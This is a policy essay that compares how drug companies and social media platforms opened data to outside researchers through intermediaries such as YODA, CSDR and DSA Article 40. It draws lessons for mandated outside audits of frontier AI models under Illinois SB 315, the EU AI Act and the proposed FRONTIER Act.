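GSK itself appointed the panel that reviewed requests for its trial data. According to *Review Board Shares Insight Into GSK's Trial Transparency Program* (Krol, 2014), the panel normally approved requests but also had to screen for "rogue reanalysis by nonexperts" and people with conflicts of interest. Its members recommended that an independent panel take over. The Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, agreed to run the review process in 2015 and appointed new members.

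The YODA Project goes further, as Ross, Waldstreicher and colleagues (2018) explain in *Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing*. YODA both sets and applies the criteria for access. Its reviewers don't know who is asking or who is paying for the research, so they can't favor a friend of the company or reject a known critic. The company also looks at each request without knowing who sent it. It can point out that a trial didn't record a particular variable, or that its own staff are already doing a similar analysis, but it can't refuse the request. YODA publishes its reviews and the company's comments. The researcher signs an agreement with Yale rather than with the company.

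| | GSK's site in 2013 | CSDR from late 2015 | YODA for Johnson & Johnson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewers | GSK | The Wellcome Trust | Yale |
| Who decides on a request | The panel | The panel, though a few companies have a veto | YODA |
| Who signs the agreement with the researcher | GSK | The company that owns the data | Yale |
| What the company still controls | Which trials it lists | Which trials it lists | The types of trial covered, which it agrees with YODA in advance |

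Vivli works more like CSDR than like YODA. A researcher searches trials from many companies and universities and submits one form. The data's owner checks the request, and either Vivli's independent panel or the owner's reviewers assess it. The researcher then signs an agreement and usually works in Vivli's secure environment. The main advantage is being able to combine trials from different companies there, which GSK's original site did not allow.

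Johnson & Johnson let YODA decide on requests, but YODA did not control which trials researchers could request. By August 2018, researchers had asked whether they could request 207 trials that weren't on Johnson & Johnson's list, and 83 were unavailable. Of those, 43 were unavailable because the trial was unfinished, the trial had ended less than 18 months before, or regulators had not yet approved the product. YODA had not rejected any formal requests, but that record does not cover the trials researchers could not formally request.

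### Few requests and few attacks

Researchers used the platforms much less than supporters had expected. Navar, Pencina and colleagues (2016), in *Use of Open Access Platforms for Clinical Trial Data*, counted requests on CSDR, YODA and SOAR through the end of 2015. Researchers had requested only 505 of the 3,255 available trials, or 15.5 percent, according to Proffitt (2016), in *Researchers Find Uses for Open Access Trial Databases*.

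By its own published counts, GSK's original panel approved 36 proposals in roughly its first year, to the end of May 2014. People also asked for 97 GSK studies that weren't yet on the site and got 74 of them, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Data Sharing One Year Later* (2014). By November 2015 the panel had received 177 proposals and granted 144, as Strom, Buyse and colleagues report in *Data Sharing* (2016). After the panel asked for more details, researchers withdrew the other 33, usually to submit a new version.

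| Platform and source | Period | Trials available | Proposals | Approved | Checking earlier results | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSDR (Strom and colleagues) | May 2013–November 2015 | 3,049 | 177 | 144 | 3 | 1 paper |
| CSDR, YODA and SOAR (Navar and colleagues) | 2013–2015 | 3,255 | 234 | 113 with signed agreements | 5 | 1 of the 5 checks |
| YODA, Johnson & Johnson trials (Ross and colleagues) | October 2014–August 2018 | 270 | 100 | 90 | 24 | 11 projects |

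The first two rows overlap, so they can't be added together. Their rejection counts also appear to conflict. Navar and colleagues counted 12 rejections across the three platforms, while Strom's panel says it denied nobody. The two groups may have classified requests to resubmit a proposal differently.

YODA's figures look much better in one respect, since researchers had requested 68 percent of its listed trials. But YODA initially listed only trials it expected to be popular and added others on request. This saves companies money on preparing data and also makes the share of trials in use look higher.

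The companies had worried that outsiders would use the data to attack their published findings or to sue them. Only 3 of the 177 proposals to CSDR were meant to confirm earlier results. Most applicants wanted to study new questions, such as which patients respond best to a treatment. Strom and colleagues concluded that the companies' fears had not come true.

At YODA, 24 of 100 requests aimed to check earlier findings. At that rate, a company that received 50 requests would expect 12 such checks, compared with about one at CSDR's rate. The counts aren't strictly comparable, because a YODA request could have several purposes. But critics may also have felt more welcome at YODA, where the company had no role in choosing the reviewers and nobody screened for "rogue" analysts.

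A single check of trial data can do serious damage. In 2015 *Restoring Study 329*, by Joanna Le Noury and colleagues, reanalyzed a GSK trial of the antidepressant Paxil in teenagers, using data GSK had made available through its site. The original paper had called the drug effective and generally well tolerated, but the reanalysis found that it worked no better than a placebo and increased harms, including suicidal thoughts and behavior. Navar and colleagues found one published check that contradicted the original result, and it was probably this one. GSK had already pleaded guilty to misbranding Paxil by then, so the public learned more from the reanalysis about the drug than about the company.

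The small number of papers was a bigger disappointment. Rutgers, the university where Strom worked, said GSK had spent millions of dollars on the system, but the panel knew of only one published paper from 144 approved proposals. The panel surveyed the researchers to find out why, but only 24 replied, and most of them were still working on their analysis. Some complained that it was hard to use data they couldn't download, especially if they wanted to combine it with other companies' data.

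More time helped only a little. By August 2018, 82 projects had received data through YODA. Of these, 11 had produced at least one publication and 19 had stopped. Some researchers had run out of time, and others lacked the statistical skills to work on the secure platform. The platform also sometimes closed without warning and lost researchers' work.

Researchers soon lost interest in Medtronic's data. After the two commissioned reviews, only four groups asked for it, none of them after January 2014. YODA approved all four requests, and two of the groups published papers. Medtronic withdrew the data in the summer of 2015.

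### Why the companies joined

Scandal best explains which companies went first, because it left them with public trust to win back. Medtronic turned to Yale two months after the *Spine Journal* reports, and GSK promised to share its data three months after its guilty plea. Johnson & Johnson's data-sharing agreement came less than three months after the company agreed to pay more than $2.2 billion over its marketing of Risperdal, an antipsychotic, and other drugs. Risperdal later had more trials on YODA's list than any other product.

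But many companies had scandals without volunteering to share data. Abbott agreed to pay $1.5 billion in 2012 over its marketing of the epilepsy drug Depakote. Less than a year later, AbbVie, which Abbott had split off to sell its drugs, sued the EMA. Scandals seem to have given companies a reason to improve their reputations without determining how.

The trade associations released their principles a month after the EMA's draft policy, which is consistent with a response to the threat of regulation. Under the principles, researchers would have to apply for data, so companies would keep more control than if a regulator published it. *The Guardian* reported that month on a leaked memo in which the industry planned to mobilize patient groups against the EMA's plans. The EMA's final policy covered publication of companies' trial reports and left patient-level data for later. The industry therefore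 avoided a mandate on the data it had offered to share, although the EMA also had its own reason to wait, which was patient privacy. The threat of regulation explains GSK's promise less well, because GSK made it eight months before the draft, though the EMA was already releasing documents by then.

Campaigners added to the pressure. *Predictors of clinical trial data sharing* says growing calls for access, including from the Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical evidence, prompted both the EMA and several companies to act.

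Journals and public funders probably did more to spread data sharing than to start it. Mello, Francer and colleagues noted in *Preparing for Responsible Sharing of Clinical Trial Data* (2013) that some journals already required authors to agree to share data and that the US government had told federal agencies to expand public access. But a company could usually publish in a different journal. In 2016 an international committee of medical editors proposed making data sharing a condition of publication, but the rule that took effect in July 2018 only required authors to state whether they would share data, and they could answer no.

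Shared costs explain why companies joined GSK's site, CSDR, but not why they wanted to share data at all. An academic organization paid $30,000 to $50,000 a year to list up to 20 studies there and support up to 10 projects, and also had to prepare the data (Rockhold, Nisen and Freeman, 2016, *Data Sharing at a Crossroads*). Building a similar site would have cost far more. Companies on CSDR could also follow their own policies on which trials to list. Johnson & Johnson and Pfizer still preferred separate systems, so the savings can't have been decisive for the largest companies.

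Some companies insisted on the right to veto requests that might help a competitor or involve a conflict of interest. Others thought this would undermine the panel's independence. The Wellcome Trust allowed the veto so that more companies would join, and by the fall of 2016 no company had used it. The veto probably wasn't what kept researchers away, since they submitted so few proposals of any kind, though they may have avoided proposals they expected a company to block.

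The companies that moved first made it awkward for the rest to refuse, and there is some direct evidence that comparing companies changes their behavior. Miller and colleagues scored 12 large companies on five requirements, such as setting a deadline for sharing and reporting how many requests they had granted. Three met all five. The researchers then gave the companies 30 days to improve before publishing a ranking. Three companies changed their policies. AstraZeneca agreed to report its requests each year, Novartis set deadlines, and Gilead considerably expanded its policy, though possibly for another reason. The number of companies that met every requirement rose only from three to four.

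These changes were easy to make, and the score mostly measured written policies. A company that refused every request could have earned full marks by reporting the refusals. Rankings may lead companies to adopt a policy more easily than to approve a difficult request.

A company could also benefit from the industry's better reputation without doing much itself. Only 20 of 30 trade association members mentioned the joint principles on their websites, and 16 referred to all five, according to *Commitments by the biopharmaceutical industry to clinical trial transparency*. Even so, companies had reported the results of 74 percent of their trials, compared with 46 percent for universities and other non-industry organizations. Public pressure on the industry may explain part of that gap, though companies also have more staff for the paperwork.

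Scandal seems to have led the first companies to share data, while the EMA's plans seem to have prompted the joint principles and GSK's existing website seems to have shaped how companies shared. The evidence is mainly the order of events. No company published its internal reasons, and Nisen and Rockhold, who both worked at GSK, wrote simply that sharing was "the right thing to do."

### Where the platforms stand now

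Sharing has spread since then, but unevenly. Medical Xpress (2021) reported that in a follow-up to Miller's study, only 7 of 42 companies fully met the standards for transparency and data sharing, and smaller companies did worst. Small companies have less money to prepare data, and the public is less likely to notice what they do.

Audits of individual trials found that access to data improved. *Data sharing from pharmaceutical industry sponsored clinical studies* (Hopkins, Rowland and Sorich, 2018) examined trials published in leading medical journals in late 2015 and found that researchers could request data from only 15 percent of them two years later. *Audit of Data Sharing by Pharmaceutical Companies for Anticancer Medicines* (2022) found that data were available on request for 136 of 304 cancer drug trials, or 45 percent. The audits sampled different kinds of trials, so the true improvement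 could be larger or smaller.

GSK, which had built the first request site, was among five companies that made fewer than 10 percent of their sampled cancer trials available. It had sold most of its cancer drugs to Novartis in 2015, so this result may not represent its other products. Still, no law prevented GSK from falling behind most of the industry in at least one field.

Johnson & Johnson has let an outside body, YODA, control access to its trial data for more than a decade. The company still names YODA as the body that decides on requests, and its scientists direct readers there in recent papers, such as *Safety, reactogenicity, and immunogenicity of Ad26.COV2.S*, a 2025 vaccine trial by Tapia-Calle, Aguilar and colleagues.

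### What carries over to AI models

YODA is the best evidence that a company can let an outside body decide which researchers get access without the harm it feared. By 2018, after almost four years of sharing Johnson & Johnson's data, YODA knew of no researcher who had passed any of it on. An AI developer could try the same approach with research credits, where the model is already public and a careless decision usually costs at most $1,000.

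Some of YODA's rules would also suit AI. A developer could comment on a proposal's feasibility without having a veto, and the intermediary could publish every request and its outcome. Rejected applicants would then get an explanation, which OpenAI and Anthropic usually don't give. Hiding the applicant's identity would make favoritism harder, but someone has to know who is applying for risky access. The intermediary could have one group judge the proposal without seeing the applicant's name and another check the applicant.

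Demand for an AI intermediary would be much higher. YODA received 100 requests for Johnson & Johnson's data in almost four years, few enough for several reviewers to read each one. Anthropic's credit program sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week. An AI intermediary would need a much larger staff or a quicker review, but it would be less likely to build an expensive system that hardly anyone used.

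The comparison is weaker for deep access, because trial data is complete when the trial ends. A company can prepare it once and give identical copies to ten teams, who can check each other's work years later. An AI model keeps running on the developer's computers, and every experiment uses computing power. The developer may also change its safeguards mid-study or replace the model within months. With a delay like the one in the Infuse reviews, many findings about a model would be out of date by the time they appeared.

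A regulator has also usually examined a drug before outsiders ask for its data. Medtronic could point out that it had reported complete information about complications to the US Food and Drug Administration during its trials, and outside researchers were reviewing a product the agency had approved in 2002. No agency has to approve a frontier model before release, so an outside evaluator may be the first independent person to see a serious problem. The research is therefore more valuable to the public, but a bad result is also more alarming to the developer.

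Drug companies mostly share data after it has lost much of its commercial sensitivity. GSK listed trials of drugs that were already approved or that it had abandoned, usually after it had published the main results. Patents also stop rivals from copying a new drug, even if they have seen the trial data. AI evaluators often want access before release, when the model is most valuable to competitors. Anyone who obtains the model's weights also has the product. So drug companies' willingness to share old trials doesn't show that they would have let Yale decide who could enter their laboratories.

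Trial data and AI models can also be misused in different ways. Someone with trial data could try to identify patients, which a secure website makes harder, or publish a false alarm about a safe drug, which other scientists with access to the same data can correct. Neither protection works against a researcher who uses a model's answers to plan a cyberattack.

An AI developer does have some material that resembles trial data, including transcripts of completed safety tests, the results behind its published safety documents and records of past incidents. It could remove personal information and details of unfixed security flaws, then let a body like YODA decide who may study the rest in a secure environment. Researchers could then check whether the company had described its own tests fairly without needing access to the model. METR and Redwood did something similar when they read OpenAI's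 transcripts of the Hugging Face attack, but they had only six days. A permanent archive would have let other researchers repeat their analysis without a new invitation from OpenAI.

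## Whether voluntary participation can last without a mandate

The drug industry's trade associations promised to share patient-level data a month after the European Medicines Agency proposed publishing it. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) offers an explanation of why companies often volunteer when they expect a law. People who want a law have to pay to organize and lobby for it. If companies voluntarily make enough of the change, the rest isn't worth the cost of a campaign. The companies do less than a law would have required, and the public saves the cost of fighting for one.

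A simplified version of the theory shows how much companies have to offer. Suppose a law on researcher access would be worth L to the public, and a campaign for it would cost c and succeed with probability q. Companies can make the campaign pointless by volunteering access worth at least

v = L − c / q

If a law requiring access would be worth $100 million to its supporters, and a $20 million campaign for it has a 50 percent chance of success, companies need to volunteer access worth $60 million to make the campaign no longer worth its cost. If the chance falls to 25 percent, $20 million is enough, and at 20 percent or less they don't need to volunteer any. Companies can therefore cut back access when a law becomes less likely, even if the access is as useful as before, though they might keep some of it to recruit researchers or reassure customers.

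Maxwell and colleagues tested the theory on releases of toxic chemicals in the United States, using membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. Companies reduced their releases more where membership had grown. Customers in those places may also have cared more about pollution, so the threat of regulation may not explain the whole difference.

Voluntary programs can also weaken demand for a law. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which fairly modest programs dissuaded voters, activists and government officials from seeking stricter environmental rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. The White House Accord, which six companies signed together, may therefore do more to prevent a law than six separate promises would.

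### What happens when the threat weakens

From 1995 to 2000, US electric utilities took part in Climate Challenge, a program they had negotiated with the Department of Energy in the hope of avoiding limits on greenhouse gases. Each utility chose its own target and could leave without penalty. Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, found that utilities that joined at the start faced more political pressure in their states and cut their emissions more than utilities that stayed out. Those that joined later faced less pressure and did no better than nonparticipants. Some may have joined mainly to avoid criticism. Nine months after the program began, a nonprofit put Virginia Power on a list of the nation's worst polluters, partly because it hadn't signed up.

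That study compares utilities under different amounts of pressure, so it can't show what a company does when a threat disappears. The World Privacy Forum's *Many Failures* provides more direct evidence. It reviews organizations that US companies set up between 1997 and about 2007 to regulate their own use of personal data. Most no longer existed by the time of the review, and the Forum concluded that such efforts faded along with the threat of regulation. But the Forum is an advocacy group, and some of the organizations may have closed for other reasons, such as the dot-com crash.

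Access to an AI model is easier to withdraw than many other voluntary improvements, because a developer decides again with each new model whether to let outsiders in. A factory that has installed a filter, by contrast, has little reason to remove it.

### How voluntary access to social media data shrank

Facebook announced its first large program for outside academics on April 9, 2018, a few weeks after the Cambridge Analytica story broke and the day before Zuckerberg testified to Congress. Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford set up an access intermediary, Social Science One, to run it. A commission of senior academics would sign confidentiality agreements, learn what data Facebook had and choose the research topics. Other academics would apply for data and for foundation grants, and would be able to publish without Facebook's approval.

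Social Science One had a lot of control over who did the research, but Facebook still had to supply the data. The founders expected this to take about two months, but it took 20, largely because of difficulties over users' privacy. In August 2019, the foundations funding the project threatened to withdraw their money. In February 2020, Facebook released a dataset covering about 38 million web links that people had shared. Facebook had added random noise to the numbers so that nobody could identify individual users.

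The data also contained a serious mistake. In September 2021, after academics had been using the data for 19 months, Facebook admitted that it left out about half of the company's US users, those whose political leanings Facebook couldn't determine. Fabio Giglietto, an Italian researcher, had noticed that the figures didn't match a report Facebook had published. The mistake may have been accidental, but academics couldn't inspect the original records, so they had to trust the company to prepare the data correctly.

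For the 2020 US election, Facebook tried working more closely with outside academics. Seventeen of them designed experiments with the company's researchers, and some of these experiments changed what consenting users saw in their feeds for three months. The academics had the final say over the papers, but only company staff could handle the raw data.

Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as its independent rapporteur. In *Independence by Permission* (2023), he praised the research as rigorous but argued that the project was not a model for future collaborations. The academics relied on company staff to tell them what data existed and which experiments were possible. They were free to publish their findings, but they could study only what Meta (formerly Facebook) allowed. OpenAI's assessors are in a similar position when they can't read the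 company's internal messages.

The first papers from the election study appeared in July 2023. One found that replacing Facebook's usual feed with a chronological one did not measurably change users' political attitudes. A year later, other researchers pointed out in *Science* that Meta had temporarily changed its algorithm around the election, which reduced the amount of untrustworthy news in the usual feed. The experiment may therefore have been a poor test of the feed people normally saw. Meta did not repeat the project for the 2024 election.

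Twitter's program required much less cooperation from the company. From January 2021, approved academics could collect up to 10 million posts a month for free, including old ones. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and the company ended free academic access in 2023. Its plans for large users started at about $42,000 a month. In a survey by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, academics reported that they had canceled, suspended or changed more than 100 studies.

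In August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that showed which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Journalists had annoyed some Facebook executives by using it to publish lists of the most popular links, which often came from right-wing commentators. Meta directed researchers to the Content Library, but journalists at commercial news organizations generally couldn't apply for access.

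The theory that platforms volunteer access to forestall regulation explains the start of Social Science One better than it explains these cutbacks. Twitter had a new owner who wanted more revenue. The EU had already passed a law on researcher access in 2022, so platforms could no longer prevent one there by volunteering. In the United States, Persily proposed a similar law after his experience with Facebook, and senators turned it into a bill, but the bill stalled. American researchers who lost access therefore had no legal right to get it back.

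### How Article 40 of the Digital Services Act works

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has special rules for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 lets researchers request nonpublic data to study systemic risks, such as harm to elections or to children. The procedure works as follows:

1. The researcher looks at the platform's published overview of its data and works out what they need.
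2. They apply through an EU website. They must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data, and promise to publish their results free of charge.
3. A national regulator vets them. The regulator in the researcher's own country can make an initial assessment, but the one in the country where the platform has its EU headquarters decides. For many of the largest platforms this is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.
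4. The regulator normally has 80 working days to decide. If it approves the application, it sends the platform a formal request that specifies the data, the deadline and the means of access, such as a secure computing environment.
5. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only if it doesn't have the data or if access would create a serious risk to security or to confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also propose an alternative. The regulator then has 15 days to decide.
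6. The researcher does the analysis and publishes it. The regulator can end access if the researcher stops meeting the conditions.

The arrangement resembles YODA, except that a regulator takes Yale's role. The platform can object but can't veto a researcher, and it can be fined up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules.

For public data, such as posts that anyone can see, researchers instead apply directly to the platform, which vets them itself. Most of the early evidence about Article 40 comes from this route. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had imposed burdensome procedures on researchers, who often received incomplete or unreliable data.

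On December 5, 2025, the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. The Commission found that X's terms prohibited eligible researchers from collecting public data with their own software and that its application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way. The fine also covered misleading blue check marks and an inadequate archive of advertisements. X challenged the fine in court, and US officials condemned it as an attack on an American company.

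The Commission had opened its investigation in December 2023, so the decision took almost two years. A right of access to AI models would need much faster enforcement, because a developer may replace a model within months.

Less evidence exists about nonpublic data because researchers could not apply for it until October 29, 2025. A researcher who applied that day could have waited until late February 2026 for a decision, or longer if the platform asked for changes.

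The DSA can also apply to an AI product that works as a search engine. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in 2025, well above the threshold. But lawmakers wrote Article 40 for data that platforms hold, and it is unclear whether a researcher could use it to run experiments on a model.

### What the AI laws and bills would compel

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. The audit requirement covers developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that these developers must hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028, or from 90 days after they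 first qualify as large developers, whichever is later. Advocates had wanted similar requirements in California's and New York's frontier AI laws, but neither law included one, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

According to the law firm Cooley (2026), SB 315 shifts from requiring companies to document how they manage risks to requiring them to demonstrate that their procedures work. The auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report and send both to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency, according to the technology supplier Carahsoft. SB 315 does not give independent researchers access to models.

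The EU's AI Act gives the regulator more power. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether a company complies with the Act, if the company's documents don't settle the question, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. Its request must state the reasons, a deadline and the possible fines. A developer that refuses risks the same fines as one that breaks the Act's other rules for general-purpose models.

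Article 92 lets the Commission decide when to evaluate a model and what to ask, but doesn't require regular audits. A university team therefore can't use it to demand access to study its own question. A member of that team could take part only if the Commission appointed them, and would then work on the Commission's question.

In the United States, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, which would create a national system. The bill went to two House committees that day, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further progress as of September.

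The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets two levels of outside review. A large frontier developer, defined as one that has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, would need an annual audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. A very large one, which has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion, would also have to hire an independent verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether the framework is good enough, including for models used only inside the company.

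The verifier would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit it first. Federal officials could read the unredacted report and the supporting material. The developer would publish a redacted version and explain its redactions, and officials could ask the Commerce Department to review any that seemed too broad. The verifier would also have to describe any important limits on its access, which would make the "meta-transparency" in Apollo's contract a legal duty.

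The FRONTIER Act does not give independent researchers a right of access, and it could prevent states from creating one. It would stop states from enforcing their own rules on outside audits and evaluations of catastrophic risk, including rules that require developers to give evaluators access to a model. Illinois' audit requirement would probably lapse. The sponsors want to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

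| Law | Regular outside audits | Access for regulators | Access for independent researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act (platforms and search engines) | Yes, every year | Yes | Yes, to data for research on systemic risks |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | No | Yes, including to the model and source code | Only as experts the Commission appoints |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Redacted audit reports, not the model | No |
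| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Yes, with continuing verification for the largest developers | Unredacted verification reports and supporting material for the largest developers | No |

### The case for a mandate

A mandate would cover companies that don't volunteer, such as xAI. The public knows least about safety at these companies, so outside review of them could be especially useful. A mandate would also help developers that are willing to allow outside review but don't want to be the only ones with published flaws.

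A legal duty is also harder to withdraw than a promise. A new owner can end a voluntary program, as Musk did at Twitter, and a developer can stop inviting a particular tester, as Anthropic did when it declined to let the UK institute test Mythos 5.1. Employee-like access was promised in September 2026, but the contracts that followed within two months were much narrower. A company required to meet a legal minimum would have less room to bargain.

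That minimum would need to cover both time and depth of access. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's release. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, wants the law to require evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Otherwise a developer could comply by giving evaluators only four days, as SecureBio received for Astra.

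### How a mandate could go wrong

A law that audits whether developers follow their own frameworks may reward weak promises. Suppose one developer promises that outsiders will test every model for 20 days, while another promises only "appropriate" testing. If the first allows 15 days, it fails the audit, while the second could pass after allowing two. The first developer's lawyers would have reason to make next year's framework vaguer. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by having a verifier judge whether the framework is adequate, but only for the largest developers.

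There may also be too few qualified evaluators. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organizations worldwide. If six developers each needed 12 full-time verifiers, twice the size of METR's team at Anthropic, they would need 72 people with rare skills. The start date in Illinois gives the field about 18 months to prepare, but a rushed expansion could fill audit teams with people who know how to check documents but not how to test models.

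Strict rules on independence could shrink the supply of evaluators further. METR has disclosed that it works from a research center that also hosts some AI company employees, and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at those companies. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that experts in the field will probably have crossed paths during their careers. A regulator that disqualified METR for these ties could be left with evaluators who are more independent but know much less about frontier models.

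The FRONTIER Act would delay the verification duty until a year after the government licenses the first organization able to take on the work. The delay avoids requiring developers to hire verifiers before any exist. But if no organization obtained a license, the duty would never begin, so developers could gain from a shortage of verifiers. The government's auditors would also report each year on the number and independence of verifiers.

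Developers may also do only what the law requires. Under SB 315, a first violation can cost up to $1 million. A developer facing a $5 million audit might prefer to pay the fine, if it didn't mind the publicity and a higher penalty next time. The FRONTIER Act's penalties of up to $1 million a day would make that a poor choice, since failing to comply for a year could cost $365 million. But a large penalty only ensures that an audit takes place, and Brundage and colleagues warn that audits could become a "checkbox exercise" without high standards.

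Required audits could also displace better voluntary work. METR's joint assessment of four developers in early 2026 covered internal models that no law required the developers to open. If the same evaluators had to spend their time on annual compliance audits, they might have no time for the next joint assessment. A developer could refuse to take part because it had already passed its audit.

These objections apply more to audits than to access. A regulator can order a company to give a researcher an account, and penalize it for each day of delay, without first agreeing on how to measure safety. Even if the researcher found nothing useful, the regulator would not have certified the model as safe.

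### Designs between a promise and a detailed rule

The FRONTIER Act's main requirement is a compromise. Developers must use a licensed intermediary, or verifier, but can choose which one. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers this to writing detailed technical standards into law, because verifiers can change their methods as models improve. The government could revoke the license of a verifier that approved a developer with inadequate safeguards, so a verifier would risk its business by being careless. The bill also protects verifiers from most lawsuits over catastrophes, which should encourage organizations to become verifiers but gives them one less reason to be careful.

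The weak point is that the developer chooses its verifier, since verifiers may compete by being easy to satisfy. The regulator could instead assign verifiers at random, as researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat. Random assignment works best when verifiers are similar, but currently an expert in biology can't easily replace an expert in deception. Alternatively, the regulator could let the developer choose from three suitable candidates and require it to keep the same one for several years, so that it couldn't dismiss a verifier for one bad report.

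Mandatory government testing would take away developers' choice about whether to participate. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed making developers submit their most powerful models to a Department of Energy program before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The requirement would cover every developer above a threshold of computing power, but a shortage of government testers could delay every release. Article 92 of the EU AI Act needs fewer staff because the European Commission can pick the models that worry it most. Developers might then take less care over models they don't expect it to pick.

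A lighter option is to make companies disclose how much outside review they allow. SB 315 requires this too, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes, and so does California's SB 53. Disclosure makes refusals visible, but it doesn't oblige developers to give anyone access.

Lawmakers could also pass a mandate that takes effect only if voluntary access falls below a stated level. In the theory of Maxwell and colleagues, this would preserve the threat of a mandate without another campaign. But both sides would have to believe the terms would be followed. In 1995, German industry promised to cut carbon dioxide emissions in return for a signal that the government would not introduce an energy tax. A new government introduced one in 1999, although manufacturers paid reduced rates. Putting the conditions in a law would make such a bargain harder to abandon, but a later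 legislature could still change it.

None of the AI laws and bills gives independent researchers the kind of access that Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives those who study social media. A law could fill this gap by requiring each very large developer to support a certain number of outside projects a year through an accredited intermediary. The developer would choose the intermediary and host the model, and the intermediary would choose the researchers. The developer could object only on the grounds in Article 40, such as a serious security risk, and a regulator would settle any dispute.

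If each project cost the developer $50,000 in computing and staff time, 20 projects a year would cost $1 million. That is about 0.03 percent of the average of $3.3 billion a year that a company must spend on AI to count as very large under the FRONTIER Act. The law could begin with black-box access and the safer kinds of grey-box access, where a badly chosen researcher can do less damage, and leave work on a model's weights to licensed verifiers.
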